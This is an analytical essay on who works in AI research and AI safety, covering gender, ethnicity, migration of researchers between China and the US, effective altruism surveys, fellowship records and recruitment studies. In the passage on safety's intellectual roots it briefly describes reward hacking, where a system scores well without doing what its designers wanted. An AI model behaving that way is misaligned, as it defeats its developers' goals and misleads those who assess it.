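### Where 12% and 18% come from

Two much lower figures for the share of women among AI researchers, 12% and 18%, still circulate widely. Both come from counts of authors at conferences, where the field publishes much of its leading work. In 2018 the magazine *WIRED* and the Montreal company Element AI counted contributors to three top machine-learning conferences in 2017 and found that 12% were women. Element AI's *Global AI Talent Report* of 2019 covered 21 conferences and put women at 18% of authors.

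The 18% figure became well known through *Discriminating Systems* (2019), by Sarah Myers West, Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They described a "diversity crisis" in the field and also reported that women were 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google.

The figures of 12%, 18% and Zeki's 27.7% do not form a trend, because each covers a different group. The first covers three very selective conferences, the second a wider range of conferences, and the third everyone in one country with a visible contribution to AI, including people who publish in medical journals. Within Zeki's own data, which uses the same definition throughout, women's share hardly changed over those years. The older counts may still describe the most selective part of the field better than Zeki does, but anyone who quotes them should give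 the year and the conferences.

### Ethnicity

The databases are far less informative about ethnicity. Zeki's figures in the AI Index cover gender, country, education and specialism, and LinkedIn's cover gender, skills and migration, but neither include race or ethnicity. Pal and colleagues use the country of a person's first degree to infer where they come from. This gives some indication of nationality, but it does not distinguish between Black and white graduates of the same British university.

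Company reports have often been used in place of missing data on AI researchers. West, Whittaker and Crawford noted in 2019 that Black people made up 2.5% of Google's workforce and 4% of Facebook's and Microsoft's. These shares are low for American employers, and close to the 2.6% of resident computer science doctorates that went to Black graduates in 2025. But the company figures cover all employees, including sales and support staff. If 400 of a company's 10,000 workers are Black, a research group of 500 could have anywhere from 0 to 400 Black members.

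Breaking the figures down by type of job helps only a little, because the standard form on which large American employers have reported race and sex to the federal government puts engineers in the same category as accountants and lawyers. Unlike degree statistics, the form classifies employees by race whatever their visa status, so a Chinese citizen who works at Google in California counts as Asian, not as a nonresident. A company that published such figures for its research teams alone could therefore show how many people in an American AI laboratory are white, which degree records cannot.

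## Migration and education records: where AI researchers come from

The workforce databases contain little about ethnicity, but many researchers post their education and jobs online, so their countries of origin can be traced. Several teams have looked up where people who had papers at a leading AI conference earned their first degrees, did their graduate work and now work. One researcher might have a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing, a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh and a job at Google in California.

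These studies treat the country where a researcher earned a first degree as the country of origin, which *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) calls a rough proxy. Someone who grew up in Shanghai but took a bachelor's degree in Toronto counts as Canadian, and a child of Indian immigrants who went to Stanford counts as American. Far more students go from China and India to Western universities than the other way, so the proxy probably understates how many researchers come from Asia.

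### MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker

Later work of this kind followed the example of MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. Its first *Global AI Talent Tracker* (2020) sampled 675 authors from 175 papers at the 2019 NeurIPS, one of the most selective conferences in AI. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covered 867 authors from 186 papers at the 2022 conference.

MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of seven percentage points, which is about right for a random sample of 186 papers. The margin would be about three points if MacroPolo had sampled the 867 authors individually. But co-authors often work in the same laboratory, so eight authors of one Tsinghua paper add less information than eight authors picked separately.

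In the 2019 sample, 29% of authors had a first degree from China, 20% from the United States, 18% from Europe and 8% from India, according to China Banking News. Most authors worked in the United States, including 56% of those with a Chinese first degree. By 2022, the Chinese share of first degrees had risen to 47%, a change far larger than the margin of error. MacroPolo found that 42% of authors worked outside their home country in 2022, down 13 percentage points from 2019. Nearly all the Indian authors in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, but a fifth of those in the 2022 sample worked in India.

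### Counts for 2025

In March 2026 The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers by almost 4,000 authors. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a larger count by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They traced more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors from first degree to current employer, using the career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the website for submitting papers to NeurIPS.

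| | MacroPolo, 2019 | MacroPolo, 2022 | The Economist, 2025 | Carnegie China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors traced | 675 | 867 | almost 4,000 | over 10,000 |
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 51% | 57% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | 18% | 12% | – |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% | 41% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% | 34% |

The two counts for 2025 differ by several percentage points, possibly because Ma and Yang could trace only about two-fifths of the authors, and people who fill in a complete profile may not be typical. In both counts, though, most researchers were educated in China, and more worked in China than in the United States.

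AI researchers at Chinese institutions are much more likely than those at American institutions to have taken their first degree in the country where they work. In The Economist's sample, 51% of authors took their first degree in China, and 68% of those worked there. This group makes up about 35% of all authors, and authors at Chinese institutions make up 37%, so more than nine in ten researchers at Chinese institutions took their first degree in China. At American institutions, only about 35% took their first degree in the United States, and just as many took it in China. China has offered foreign scientists special visas and research grants, but with little success, according to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026).

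According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), China and India both award more AI-related bachelor's degrees than the United States, and China also awards more PhDs. These figures partly fill a gap in the OECD's data, which omit both countries.

NeurIPS papers may overstate China's share of the most advanced work. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, whereas many leading American researchers work at secretive companies that publish less. But MacroPolo notes that studies based on citations tend to give China an even larger share of AI research than studies based on conferences.

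### Chinese researchers in the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang followed the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. The result is close to the historical rate. An earlier CSET study found that 91% of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later.

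Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, the share working in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to The Economist, so more people seem to be going home. This group includes people who studied in Britain or Singapore and people who finished their studies after 2019, but it excludes anyone who no longer publishes. A Chinese graduate who became a professor in Beijing is likely to remain in the sample, while a classmate who joined OpenAI may not, so the share who return could look higher than it is. Sheehan and Zhuang avoid this problem by looking up the same people again, but their method cannot detect a fall in new arrivals. They suspect that more talented Chinese students now stay in China from the start.

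Any such fall has not yet greatly reduced the share of top AI researchers at American organisations who graduated from Chinese universities. KrASIA puts that share at 38% in 2022 and The Economist puts it at 35% in 2025, but Carnegie China found a rise of four percentage points over the same period.

### The authors behind DeepSeek

Conference papers don't show who builds the most capable Chinese systems. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examines the researchers who wrote five papers from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised its American rivals in January 2025. It gives institutional histories for 201 of the 223 researchers. Of these, 111 (55%) had only worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution at some point, including 31 who were there for just one year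 and 15 who were at one in 2025.

An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) added two papers, which raised the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 whose histories are known, 145 (54%) had never studied or worked outside China, and 80 had some American affiliation. Most of those 80 now work in China.

The figures on foreign experience are probably too high. Zegart and Johnston took the authors' career histories from OpenAlex, a catalogue that uses software to match publications to people. Their list of the authors' American institutions includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Texas. These are unlikely employers for people who build language models, so some entries probably belong to doctors or chemists with the same names. Chinese names are easy to confuse when written in the Latin alphabet. These errors add foreign jobs to careers spent entirely in China, so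 the true share of authors who never left is probably higher than half. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China.

DeepSeek is only one company, and its author lists include people who labelled data or worked in business and compliance. Still, its models show that a team trained almost entirely in China can build systems close to the best in the world.

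### Movement to the United States

According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year. These figures come from Zeki's data on authors and inventors and appear to describe net flow (arrivals minus departures). Stanford HAI's chart shows a US net flow of 26 in 2025, apparently a monthly average, down from a peak of 325 in 2022.

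Net flow can fall sharply while arrivals stay the same. If it fell by 80% to 26, it must have been about 130 a year earlier. If 1,000 researchers arrived every month and departures rose from 870 to 974, net flow would fall from 130 to 26. The headline figures are evidence that the country gains fewer researchers from migration than it used to, but they do not establish that 89% fewer people come.

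They also provide little information about China, because Zeki covers only people outside it. In 2025 the net flows of the 21 countries in the chart add up to 0.3, almost zero, as expected if the chart counts only moves among those countries. In that case, it leaves out researchers who move between Beijing and Boston. The reported fall would then be compatible with Chinese migration in either direction. Recent moves may also be missing because people are slow to update their profiles, which would push the latest figures closer to zero.

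India had the largest net loss in 2025, at about 17 people a month. The United States had a net gain of 26 a month, or about 310 a year, which is 0.14% of the 220,520 authors and inventors already there. A change in migration will therefore take years to alter the makeup of the American field, except among students and new recruits.

### How well "white and male" describes the field

The trackers do not record race, but their data put an upper limit on the share of researchers who are white. About 51% of the NeurIPS authors in The Economist's sample had a first degree from China, and nearly all of them are presumably Chinese. At most about 49% of the authors could therefore be white, and the true share is lower because the rest include Indians, Koreans and Asian Americans. If three-quarters of the white authors are men, white men make up at most 37% of the total.

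American institutions are the harder case, since they employ fewer Chinese researchers. About 35% of their authors have an American first degree, 35% a Chinese one, and 30% a degree from somewhere else. Suppose that 58% of the American-educated authors are white, as among US residents who earned computer science doctorates in 2025, and let *w* be the white share of those from elsewhere. The white share of all authors at American institutions is then

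0.35 × 0.58 + 0.30*w* ≈ 0.20 + 0.30*w*.

If half of the authors from elsewhere are white, white people make up 35% of all authors, and white men make up about 26% if three-quarters of the white authors are men. Even if everyone from elsewhere were white, the white share of all authors would be only 50%. But the white share of those from elsewhere must be well below 100%, because Indians alone made up 11% of the researchers at American institutions in 2019. The large share of American doctorates that go to nonresidents also suggests this.

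"Male" is a much better description of AI researchers. Men are a large majority in all 21 countries in Zeki's data. China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to figures from the data firm Digital Science in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. But men would still be the majority worldwide unless well over half of China's researchers were women.

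Ethnicity is therefore more informative than gender for the composition claim. If safety researchers are mostly white, they differ from the field as a whole, and the reason must be how people enter safety work or who wants to do it.

### Leading researchers and company teams

A critic could reply that "white and male" describes the people with power and a public voice rather than the average author. Some evidence suggests that the top of the field is less Chinese than the rest. MacroPolo also counted the 955 authors whose papers NeurIPS selected for talks in 2022, whom it regards as roughly the top 2% of researchers. *Behind the U.S.-China AI Race* (zhangxinyue, 2025) gives what appear to be the figures for this group: 28% had an American first degree and 26% a Chinese one. Among all accepted authors that year, the shares were 18% and 47%. However, a talk is a sign of a highly rated paper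 rather than a senior job, and many doctoral students give them.

The evidence from companies is mixed. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, less than half the share among NeurIPS authors at American institutions. But the contributors include marketing, design and leadership staff. If only half of them were researchers, and none of the others had studied in China, the share among the researchers would be 30%. According to a leaked staff list, half of the researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" were from China. Five of the 12 founders of Elon Musk's xAI are of Chinese descent, according to zhangxinyue.

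Chinese researchers also reach senior academic posts in the United States. Of the 87 who stayed in Sheehan and Zhuang's study, 40 are professors at American universities, 41 work for companies and three founded their own. These counts don't cover chief executives or the people journalists quote about AI, who may well be whiter than the researchers who write the papers. Testing that would require counting executives and public figures using the same measure of origin as the trackers.

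## Community surveys and programme records: who works on AI safety

No census of AI safety workers exists, and no degree or licence defines the group. The available figures come from surveys of communities that many safety workers belong to, records of programmes that train them, and databases of safety papers, each of which covers a different part of the field.

### Effective altruists

The EA Survey, a regular questionnaire for members of the effective altruism (EA) movement, had 2,078 respondents in 2024. Of those who answered the question on gender, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, and 4.9% were nonbinary or described their gender in another way. Three-quarters were White and 10.3% were Asian. The median age was 31. About 70% placed themselves on the political left or centre-left, and 4.5% on the right.

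Nearly 80% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the top 200, and almost 30% had attended one in the top 25. This is only indirect evidence that they are "wealthy", as critics say, because some students at highly ranked universities come from families that aren't.

The White share of respondents fell from 88.5% in 2017 to 75.0% in 2024, while women's share stayed between 26% and 30%. People who joined the movement recently include a higher share of women and a lower share of White people than those who joined early on. The higher share of women among recent joiners could mean that recruitment has changed or that women leave sooner than men. If only recruitment had changed, women's share of all respondents should have risen. It stayed roughly flat, which is some evidence that women leave sooner, or at least stop answering the survey sooner.

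Nobody knows the true makeup of the movement or can check how well the respondents represent it. Less committed members are probably less likely to answer. The number of people who stated their gender also fell by 41% between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, from 3,245 to 1,916, so a change of two or three percentage points between those years may reflect only who took part.

EA respondents are an imperfect substitute for safety researchers, since the movement also works on global health and farm animals. Although respondents rank AI risk among the most important causes, only 18.5% named research, on any subject, as their main career strategy. Men chose research more often than women (20.2% compared with 14%). At those rates, women would be about 21% of the men and women who pursue research, compared with 27.7% of those in the survey. The survey is better evidence about the people safety organisations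 can recruit through EA than about the people they employ.

### Alignment researchers on LessWrong

In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 125 people who do technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that 84% were male and that men outnumbered women by about nine to one. These figures are consistent if about 9% were women and the rest gave another answer or none. Most respondents were under 30. About 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative.

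About 11 of the 125 people in the sample (9%) were women. If women made up 24% of alignment researchers, which is their share of new computer science doctorates in the United States, a random sample of this size would contain about 30 women and would almost never contain as few as 11.

But the sample was not random, because almost everyone in it came through posts on LessWrong, a forum for the "rationalist" community, which discusses how to reason well and has worried about AI for many years. A university researcher who publishes on alignment but never reads the forum had little chance of taking part. The survey therefore cannot show whether alignment research as a whole was unusually male in 2024 or only LessWrong was. It did reach influential people, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% of respondents said they were helping to lead an alignment organisation.

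### Training programmes

Many people enter the field through fellowships and courses, whose records show who applies and who gets in. One of the largest is MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each round. The table uses the counts in MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*. "Passed" means an applicant met the mentors' standard. MATS had to estimate this for the two earliest rounds.

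| Round | Applicants who stated a gender | Women among them | Applicants who passed | Women among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 517 | 24.4% | 47 | 29.8% |
| 8.0 | 845 | 27.0% | 56 | 21.4% |
| 9.0 | 700 | 29.3% | 68 | 30.9% |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 1,373 | 31.3% | 107 | 28.0% |

Over the four rounds, 7.8% of the women and 8.2% of the men passed, so selection barely changed the gender balance. Women's share of applicants rose in every round, but many applicants are missing from the gender figures. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, 837 more than the table includes. If all 837 were men, women would be only 19% of applicants.

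ARENA, a course in London that teaches machine-learning skills for safety work, is much smaller. Women were six of its 27 participants (22%) in one round, ten of 29 (34%) in the next, and seven of 26 (27%) in the round that ended in June 2026. Each change in the share reflects a difference of only three or four women. Over the three rounds, 28% of participants were women.

These records mostly describe newcomers. Women seem to have been much rarer among established researchers, at least until recently. In its winter 2023–24 round, MATS had four men for every woman among its fellows and twelve men for every woman among its mentors. The mentors matter more for the agenda claim because they propose the projects and choose who works on them.

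Newcomers change the field's gender balance slowly, as in AI research generally. If a safety field with 10% women doubled in size and 28% of the newcomers were women, women's share of the field would rise to only 19%.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed 51 experts on the safety and governance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. About half worked at companies trying to build AGI. Thirty-two were men, 14 were women and five preferred not to say. Governance may attract more women than technical alignment does, which would help explain why this group was more mixed than AE Studio's.

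Applicants to MATS show such a difference in interests. Among 719 people who applied to two of its rounds in 2024 and stated their gender, interest in AI governance leaned most towards women, and interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, leaned most towards men. In AE Studio's survey, Berg and colleagues found that women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, and more likely to want other disciplines involved. The survey included only about 11 women, too few to establish this. Still, the two results together give the agenda claim some support, because they suggest that a field with more women might divide its effort differently, though they give no sign that it would abandon work on advanced AI.

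### How programmes find their recruits

Training programmes tend to find people through the existing community. BlueDot Impact says over 10,000 people have taken its introductory courses. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that 20% of the people accepted onto BlueDot Impact's March 2024 alignment course had heard about it through the EA community, and another 15% through 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA.

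BlueDot accepted 63% of the applicants who came from LessWrong and 58% of those from 80,000 Hours, but only 14% of those who came through LinkedIn advertisements. Assessors did not use where applicants came from in their decisions. Jones suggests that applicants from the first two sources were more likely to share BlueDot's way of thinking about AI safety and to have planned how they could contribute. They also handed in good projects more often, so their higher acceptance rate was not simply favouritism.

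ARENA advertises in narrow channels, including the 80,000 Hours job board and its own mailing list, because it wants people who already know something about AI safety. At MATS, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type of reference (MATS, 2026). These practices make sense for programmes with few places, but they also make the field's makeup depend partly on who its members know. The field can therefore stay mostly Western even if people elsewhere are just as worried about AI.

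Participants from richer countries also tend to do better once they are on a course. In the BlueDot data, 94% of the participants whom Jones classed as strong came from countries with an average income above $20,000 per person, compared with 81% of the others. Jones mentions education, free time and internet quality as possible reasons. An unreliable connection, for example, can hold back even a talented and motivated participant.

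Adding the programmes' figures together would count some people more than once, because about a fifth of the alumni of nine late-stage fellowships had attended at least one other fellowship.

### Authors of safety papers

Many more people publish on AI safety than fill in community surveys. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for keywords from AI safety and AI ethics, then had a language model check the results. They found 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors, of whom 9,634 had used only safety keywords, 7,264 only ethics keywords, and 3,792 both.

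Most safety authors are probably not effective altruists. If 18.5% of all EA Survey respondents pursue research, that is about 380 people. Even if the survey reached only one in five of the movement's researchers, and all of those researchers work on AI safety, they would number about 1,900, a fifth of the authors who published on safety alone.

The count of authors is broad, however. It includes students who contributed to only one paper and people who study robustness, which means keeping a system reliable when its inputs change. People can work on robustness without fearing human extinction. Only 1,233 of the safety-only authors had two or more papers in the collection. EA members could be a small minority of everyone who publishes on safety and still be a large part of the group that works full time on catastrophic risks.

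Roytburg and Miller also studied collaborations among authors with at least two papers, and found that 83% stay within one of the two fields. Yet 51% of these authors had used keywords from both fields, which suggests that many individuals work across a division that critics and defenders of AI safety often treat as fixed. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because people who write more papers are more likely to use a keyword from each list.

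### Safety research in China

According to *AI safety*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, 21% of English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 had an author at an American organisation and 12% had an author at a Chinese one. Over that period, the annual number of articles grew by 66% in the United States and by 365% in China, so the ratio of Chinese to American articles nearly tripled.

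China still accounts for a smaller share of safety research than of AI research as a whole. The table compares the most-cited tenth of articles in each, using figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* and *The state of global AI research*.

| Authors' location | Top-cited safety articles | Top-cited AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 36% |
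| China | 20% | 31% |
| Europe | 15% | 19% |

The safety column has almost three American articles for every Chinese one, compared with only about 1.2 in the column for all of AI. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported a similar difference in earlier papers, from 2017 to 2021, when 5% of American AI research was about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese research.

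The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the observatory leaves out articles that have neither an English title nor an English abstract. Its figures are also based on authors' employers, not their nationality or ethnicity, so a Chinese citizen who writes about AI safety at Berkeley counts towards the American total. If American safety research resembles the rest of American AI research, where about 35% of leading conference authors took their first degree in China, many of its authors are Chinese.

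### How safety compares with AI as a whole

To test the composition claim, we need to compare people who work on AI safety with people who work on AI generally. For gender, the table gives women as a share of women and men combined, leaving out everyone else where the source allows it.

| Group | Women |
|---|---|
| EA Survey respondents, 2024 | 28% |
| AE Studio's alignment researchers, 2024 | about 10% |
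| MATS applicants who passed, summer 2026 | 28% |
| ARENA participants, three rounds to June 2026 | 28% |
| AI authors and inventors in the US, 2025 | 28% |
| New US computer science doctorates, 2024 | 24% |
| People hired as a "member of technical staff" in the US, 2025 | 18% |
| New US doctorates labelled AI, 2024 | 17% |

The 28% figure recurs across so many groups partly by coincidence. The EA respondents live all over the world and most are not technical researchers, while the American authors include biologists who build AI models. But other comparisons give similar results. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed 327 language technology researchers, of whom 67% were men and 25% were women. Among EA respondents, the figures are 69% and 26%.

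AI safety is therefore mostly male, but so is AI research. The people now entering safety work through MATS and ARENA are no more male than American AI authors, and they are less male than people who earn doctorates in AI. The exceptions are AE Studio's respondents and the MATS mentors of 2023–24, only about 8% of whom were women. There is some evidence, then, that the field's established technical researchers are unusually male, although it is two or three years old and comes from small groups.

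The result for race is different. 75% of EA respondents are White, a higher share than in any comparable group of AI researchers. Among US residents who earned computer science doctorates in 2025, 58% were White. About half of the authors at that year's NeurIPS conference had taken their first degree in China, so at most about half can have been White. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) asked AI researchers their race, and 60% chose White, 26% Asian and 1% Black. The field has become more Chinese since that survey.

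Much of the difference comes from where effective altruists live. About 34% of respondents to the 2024 survey were in the United States, 13.5% in Britain and 32% elsewhere in Europe. The great majority of respondents in Britain and the rest of Europe are White. If their share is 90%, about 62% of respondents everywhere else would have to be White to bring the total to 75%. That 62% is close to the 58% among American residents with new computer science doctorates.

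The EA movement also has few members in the countries that train most AI researchers. About 7% of respondents live in low- and middle-income countries, roughly half of them in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines combined. So at most 3% or 4% of respondents live in China, where 37% to 41% of NeurIPS authors worked in 2025. Of the critics' adjectives, "Western" is the one on which effective altruists and AI researchers differ most, and the high White share is largely a result of that difference.

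The same may not be true of safety researchers. MATS collects data on race but considers the results hard to interpret because the groups are small and many answers are missing. The publication data show that safety research is more American than AI research in general, but they cannot show what share of safety researchers are White.

### Advocates outside the research field

Many people who publicly call for caution about advanced AI neither do safety research nor belong to the effective altruism (EA) movement. The best-known appeal, a one-sentence statement from May 2023, called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI and were prominent researchers long before EA existed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did Chinese scientists such as Ya-Qin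 Zhang and Yi Zeng. The most famous signatories are men who made their careers in AI, however, so the list is weak evidence against the claim that concern about AI comes mainly from men.

The October 2025 appeal drew signatures from a much wider range of people. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Signatories included Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump; Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama; Prince Harry and his wife Meghan; and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Several prominent conservatives signed, although conservatives are rare in both the EA Survey and AE Studio's sample.

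Lists of signatories cannot show what share of worried people are women or conservatives, because organisers look for famous names from different camps and signing a statement takes far less commitment than choosing a career. The lists do show that "advocates" of AI safety can mean two different groups. Safety researchers are mostly male, like other AI researchers, and probably more Western. Campaigners and signatories are more varied, and an EA survey provides little information about them.

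Chinese scientists are among these advocates. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, has taken part with Hinton and Bengio in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compiles public statements about these risks from leading technical and policy figures in both countries. In February 2025 China launched a national network for AI safety and development, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Carnegie also links discussion of catastrophic risk in China to growing interest in international coordination.

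Official bodies may have diplomatic reasons for talking about safety, so a new institute is weaker evidence of personal worry than a scientist's own statement. But international involvement in studying the risks is broad. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Singer and Munga (2026) call that report the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. It reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses.

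## Interviews and workplace studies: how people join, stay and leave

Recruiting through friends can keep a group mostly male even if no one in it prefers men, and open recruitment can reduce the imbalance. Suppose women are 30% of the people who could do a job but only 10% of those doing it. If every recruit is a friend of a current member, and friends resemble members, women's share will stay near 10%. If half of the recruits instead answer open advertisements, and those applicants reflect the wider pool, women will be 20% of the next intake. If friends of that intake make up half of the following one, and advertisements again supply the rest, women's share of new recruits will rise to 25%.

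Recruiting at a few universities or relying on a few funders can have a similar effect, because people elsewhere may never hear of the field or find the money to enter it. The field can then lose the gains from recruitment when people leave.

### How the AI safety community recruits

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues examined how the AI safety community recruits people and forms its beliefs. They analysed its web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

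Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imagined computer science student at an American research university who is interested in the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums, and takes a job building language models while reading safety papers from the forums in their spare time. Ahmed and colleagues consider this path close to many real careers. It also fits the records of BlueDot's alignment course, where more than a third of the people accepted had come through the EA community or 80,000 Hours.

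Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business FTX, gave grants to many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund dissolved after FTX went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong". It therefore did not depend on this one donor, though it may depend on a few others.

The study supports one version of the agenda claim. Newcomers encounter the ideas of EA, longtermism and existential risk through the same network that advises them on careers and funds their projects, and this probably affects which problems they study. But a woman who joined the same campus group, read the same book and applied for the same grants might well choose similar problems. Showing that gender or race also matters would require comparing people of different genders or races who entered by the same route.

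The study also has no comparison group, because Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and leave out parallel ones such as AI ethics. Economists and physicists also find jobs through people they know and depend on a few funders. The study appeared in a special issue with a critical outlook. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes its argument that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what can appear in mainstream computer science publications. This outlook is a reason to look for other evidence, but it does not make the study's descriptions wrong.

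An agenda that began in a small circle can be useful to people outside it. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were concerned with existential risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned their concern into five technical problems. They include reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and keeping a system reliable when conditions differ from those in its training data. Both also matter to people who care only about present-day AI.

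However, a close community may be worse at catching its own mistakes. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but may have deprived them of some of its strengths. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. With so few papers sampled, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The sample also included no other AI papers, so it cannot show that alignment researchers check each other's work less than other AI researchers do.

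### Methods, mentors and costs

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to learn why so few studies of AI risk collect data directly from people, for example through experiments or interviews. They recruited mainly through one international conference, and over 90% of the respondents were in North America or Europe.

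Sociotechnical researchers, who examine AI together with its users and institutions, preferred studies of people more strongly than technical researchers did and worked with other disciplines more often. But researchers across disciplines largely agreed on how serious four example risks were, including human extinction. A field's mix of disciplines may therefore affect how its members study a risk more than how seriously they take it.

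Lack of time and money also affects what researchers study. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time as the largest barrier to studying people (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3). Effects on their careers scored only 0.9. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another could not run a neuroscience study that would have cost about $300,000. A difference that large would push researchers towards computational work whatever their gender or nationality.

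Some interviewees had met resistance from mentors. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks, planned to include other topics while keeping the project looking like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies of people because, she said, "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman". Her case is evidence that gender can affect what someone studies, but not in the direction the agenda claim predicts, because she chose the majority's methods to be taken seriously. If many women feel the same pressure, hiring more of them may change a group's agenda less than critics expect.

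Smaller interview projects have looked for dissenters and outsiders. For *The Seeker's Game*, a visitor to Berkeley in February 2023 formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked casually with about 30, most of them involved in alignment to some extent. Among other questions, the visitor asked for an example of an opinion that was hard to voice. The answers can illustrate social pressure but cannot show how common it is. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. Most of the 18 came through outreach from the team's earlier article, so people who had already given up were probably hard to reach.

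### Why people leave jobs in AI

*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot survey of people who research or apply AI at companies and universities. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 1,260 people took part and 796 gave complete responses. Most were satisfied with their employer overall, but 19% had thought at least several times a year about leaving for reasons related to diversity and inclusion. The published percentages imply that 15% of the men had done so, compared with 21% of everyone else. This difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

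The gap was wider for microaggressions, which are subtle slights and everyday bias. More than half of the women and gender minorities said they had experienced them at work, compared with at most 30% of the men. Disabled respondents reported some of the worst experiences and thought about leaving significantly more often than others.

Women were 61% of the sample, far above their share of the field, because the team advertised heavily through groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI. This imbalance alone would not distort a comparison between men and women, but the respondents of each gender may not have been typical. Women with bad experiences had more reason to answer, and men who follow such groups may notice bias more than other men do. These effects could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

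The survey also covered only current employers and employers that respondents had left within the past year, so it missed anyone who left AI earlier. Thinking about leaving an employer is also different from leaving the field.

People may leave for reasons other than open discrimination. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, interviewed workers from underrepresented groups on AI teams. One had left largely because their employer was no longer interdisciplinary and wanted each person to pick a single role. Another stayed because of the team's mission, a good manager and good colleagues. Safety organisations may be able to offer a strong sense of mission, but Bo and colleagues heard complaints similar to the first worker's from researchers whose interests crossed disciplines.

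### Harassment in effective altruism

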